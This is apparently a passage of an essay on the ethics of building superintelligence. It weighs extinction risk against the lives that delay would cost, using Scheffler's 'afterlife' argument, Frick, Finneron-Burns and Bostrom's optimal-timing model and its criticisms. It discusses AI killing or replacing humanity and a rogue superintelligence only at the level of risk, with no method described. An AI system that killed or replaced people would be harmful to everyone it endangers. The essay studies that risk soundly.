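| People build superintelligence | A few companies and governments | Yes, if they act together | Cures and wealth, for as long as they wait | Possibly nobody |

Parents have little choice about dying, since they would die even if they had no children. If AI killed everyone, the arrival of humanity's successor would be the cause of death. The blogger Nostalgebraist writes that "Every generation dies, and bequeaths the world to posterity", and suspects that people who fear AI really want to keep control of the future forever. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, a reply to that post, points out that earlier generations would have fought anyone who proposed to let all their children die and replace them with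 machines.

The older worker has no say either, but her employer does, and most people are in the same position with AI companies. But she survives the decision and can look for another job or demand compensation, so her case fits AI that takes people's jobs much better than AI that kills them.

A founder can choose who takes over his company, but he can't stay forever. People who think superintelligence is coming regardless see humanity in much the same position, so they want careful developers to choose the heir. If superintelligence can be avoided, humanity is more like a founder who never ages and can stay as long as he likes. Which comparison is right depends on whether premise 3 is true, so the founder's case can't settle whether to accept that premise.

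The couple come closest to AI developers, because they can choose whether to create their successor. But having a child doesn't normally endanger other people. If a doctor told the couple that this pregnancy had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on Earth, hardly anyone would think the decision was theirs alone, however much they wanted a child.

The couple can stay childless whatever their neighbours do, whereas one company can't keep superintelligence out of the world by stopping alone. Humanity would die out if every couple refused to have children, but not if every developer refused to build superintelligence.

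### Why it matters that others live on

In all four ordinary cases, other people are still there afterwards. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Afterlife* (2012, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*) that this matters to us far more than we notice. He doesn't believe that anyone survives death, and uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die.

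Scheffler asked his audience to suppose that they would each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thought most people would feel "profound dismay", even though they wouldn't be there to see it. He didn't expect them to weigh the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture and injustice to decide whether the collision was good on balance. Scheffler inferred that people care about more than their own experiences, and that to value something is partly to want it to last.

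The knowledge would also change how people lived. Scheffler's example is a scientist looking for a cure for cancer. Success may be decades away, so the asteroid would probably come first, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. Much of medicine, engineering and political reform would become pointless for the same reasons.

Part of the dismay is grief for particular people, since the asteroid would kill everyone's surviving friends and children. Scheffler therefore added a second scenario, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more. Everyone alive lives out their natural life, but no one comes after them. If that prospect still fills us with dread, the dread can't be about our loved ones dying early.

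Everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, and people know this and still keep working. Scheffler thinks they would become discouraged if they learned that nobody would live after them. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

If he is right, the comfort in the succession analogy doesn't apply to the end of humanity. A dying teacher may be consoled that her pupils will go on without her, but not if the same event kills them too.

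Someone who would welcome AI successors could answer that the machines would live on as our descendants. That might console some people more than others. A mathematician might be glad for an AI to finish her proof, but a cancer researcher's work would be useless to beings that don't get cancer. And if someone hoped her village would keep up its harvest festival, nobody would be left to hold it.

Scheffler admitted that he was guessing how people would react, and he didn't say that everybody would react that way. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Robin Hanson doubts that people would fall apart. He points out that people cooperate much more in real disasters than in disaster films, and he expects that the last generation would be sad but take their lives more seriously. Callard replies that a flood gives people something to do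 together, while the infertility scenario gives them only terrible knowledge. She finds that scenario more horrifying than her own death.

A survey by Schubert and colleagues provides some evidence for Hanson's side. It asked people about human extinction in plain terms and found that they did not consider it uniquely bad. But the case against the succession analogy requires only the weaker claim that one's own death is easier to accept when others survive, not that people despair. Hanson accepts something close to this. He compares losing humanity's future to watching from a colony on Mars as an asteroid kills the other 99% of the human race.

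### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. With extinction, the main difference seems to be that no one will survive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters.

One view is that extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this with the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. On that second view, the right response to humanity's value is to sustain it. For example, someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

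These views lead to different conclusions about AI. If the number of happy lives is what matters, conscious AIs might supply far more of them than people could, and replacing humanity might even be an improvement. If we instead have reason to sustain humanity itself, a larger number of happy machines wouldn't make up for its loss, just as the spread of Spanish wouldn't make up for the death of Welsh. But Frick's approach leaves open what counts as humanity surviving, and a transhumanist could argue that people who had moved their minds into computers would still be part of it.

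Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would make existing people suffer or die.
- It would cause psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns assesses these reasons as a contractualist, someone who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, only a person with something at stake can object. People who will never exist can't object, and neither can a civilisation, so she accepts only the reasons about suffering, death and trauma. If everyone freely decided not to have children and was content with that, it is hard to see whom they would have wronged.

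A view of extinction that gives no weight to future generations is about the least demanding one a philosopher could defend, but it still condemns a company that risks people's lives without their consent. Everyone put at risk has an objection to building superintelligence. However, cancer patients also have an objection to holding off, because if superintelligence could have saved them, they may ask why others chose to wait.

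### The lives that delay would cost

The most serious challenge to the contrast between mortality and choice is that, if superintelligence could cure ageing, people who chose not to build it would be allowing deaths from old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

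Bostrom's calculations are about the interests of people now alive, and leave out future generations. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is now, and at that death rate a person would live about another 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

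(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. By the same formula, even a child with 80 years ahead of her should accept a risk of 94%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people want to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ without superintelligence, or 1 in 40, and *m*₁ with it, or 1 in 1,400. The wait that gives people the longest average life is

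*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
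| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when the danger is great and safety work progresses slowly but steadily. If progress is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if there is hardly any progress, people die while they wait and gain little from waiting.

The answers can change a lot with people's preferences. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their future, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should again launch at once. Most people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and when Bostrom accounts for this, the best choice becomes somewhat more cautious. Even then, if the risk starts high and falls by 10% a year, they should launch when the risk is still about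 one in five.

He also suggests that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system directly. If so, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before putting the system to full use.

People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from developing AI quickly and the least to lose, so giving them extra weight would shorten the wait further. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

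One of Bostrom's assumptions makes short delays look much deadlier than they are. He gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The totals differ because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which prevents 160 million expected deaths. The delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, even if superintelligence would have stopped all deaths the day it arrived. Using the real death rate of about 0.8% a year in Bostrom's formula raises the optimal delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but a delay of several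 years would still be worthwhile.

The surgery comparison also leaves out Scheffler's point about the people who outlive us. When a patient dies in surgery, her children and friends survive her, and she can take that into account when she agrees to the operation. In the case Bostrom compares to surgery, eight billion people would live or die together, and most of them have not agreed to the risk. One commenter on the online version of the paper objected that people want things that no count of healthy years can capture, such as for the world not to end. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might then have died out long ago.

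Bostrom replied that he did not endorse this way of evaluating the choice as the whole truth, and meant to examine only one part of a complicated question. He granted that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a study of how to minimise the risk of extinction, a question he had set aside. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (D. Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

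A defender of Bostrom can say that most people care mainly about those now alive. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, and voters rarely ask what a policy will do for people in the year 3000. That is a fair reason to take today's deaths seriously. But parents also care about grandchildren who haven't been born, and someone can rank her own family above distant generations and still be unwilling to risk both at once.

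Refusing superintelligence for ever would mean giving up a great deal if it could do what Bostrom hopes, and those who favour a permanent ban ought to say so. A delay is easier to defend. In Bostrom's own table, the best delay is nine years or more when the risk is 50% and researchers are reducing it by 10% a year. His result also depends on there being no other way to save the dying. He thinks that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait fifty years and launch superintelligence when it was much safer. Funding ordinary medical research, and narrow AI that helps with it, therefore reduces how much people lose by not building superintelligence.

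Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy. He lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing AI development into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban, and notes that no one fully controls when superintelligence arrives.

### An end that comes anyway

Humanity won't last forever, even if nobody builds superintelligence. In about a billion years the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for people, and something else may well kill them first. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, reviews a book in which the critic Adam Kirsch calls this "logic of impermanence" hard to refute. If humanity is mortal, perhaps it is more like a person than the contrast between them suggests.

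Humanity's eventual end doesn't justify ending it now, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that his victim would have died anyway. Scheffler considers the worry about humanity's eventual end in a passage in Oxford University Press' *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*. Alvy Singer, the hero of the film *Annie Hall*, refuses as a boy to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the end is billions of years away, and they wouldn't laugh if it were only months away.

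Callard raises a harder version of the objection. If our lives have meaning only because others will follow us, then the last generation's lives will have none. The generation before it will have lived for the sake of people whose lives are meaningless, and so on back to us. She calls humanity a "pyramid scheme" and suspects we avoid noticing this only because we think the end is far off.

Hanson answers with a result from game theory. If two players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If the game might end after any round but probably won't, they can keep cooperating. Likewise, each generation can reasonably expect another to follow, even though one generation will be wrong. Hanson also suggests that people may want humanity's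 story to reach a certain length, and that this would be enough.

The pyramid collapses only if *all* the value of a life comes from later people. A nurse who eases a patient's pain has done some good even if the world ends the next day. Hanson's idea of a long enough story also gives people a reason to avoid an early end, unless they think the story is already complete.

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose preparing AI successors to carry on what is valuable in human life if a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction, but accepts as a fair reply that having no plan for the worst could be irresponsible. He argues that if people could build an AI strong enough to protect the successors from a rogue superintelligence, it should be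 able to protect people too.

Like Scott Alexander, Erler doubts that successors without consciousness would be worth having. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant books that nobody would ever consciously read. Successors also make sense as insurance only if they are safe, since unsafe ones might cause the loss they are meant to insure against.

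### One person among eight billion

To a bus driver in Lagos, superintelligence may seem as unavoidable as old age, because she can't stop a company in San Francisco from training a model. Building superintelligence looks like a choice, unlike ageing, only when one talks about humanity as a whole, and humanity doesn't make decisions. *‘Humanity’*, also by Finneron-Burns, notes that people often talk about humanity almost as if it were a corporate body, separate from the human beings who belong to it. A sceptic could say that the contrast between ageing and building superintelligence is persuasive because of this way of talking.

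The contrast holds only for people taken together, but it requires only that they be able to act jointly, not that humanity have a mind of its own. If everyone on Earth agreed today to stop ageing, they would all still be a day older tomorrow, whereas developers who agreed to stop building more capable models could do so.

The difference matters to the bus driver even if she can do nothing about it. A person killed by lightning and a person killed by a drunk driver had equally little say, but only the drunk driver's victim was wronged. Likewise, nobody is to blame for the bus driver's aging, but if a company takes a one-in-ten chance of killing her, she can fairly ask who gave it permission.

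She may still decide not to spend her days worrying about AI, just as sensible people don't spend theirs worrying about death. That could be wise for her, but it doesn't excuse the company. She also has some influence, however small. If joining a campaign had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing everyone's death, it would save about eight lives in expectation, and an engineer who would be hard to replace has a much better chance than that.
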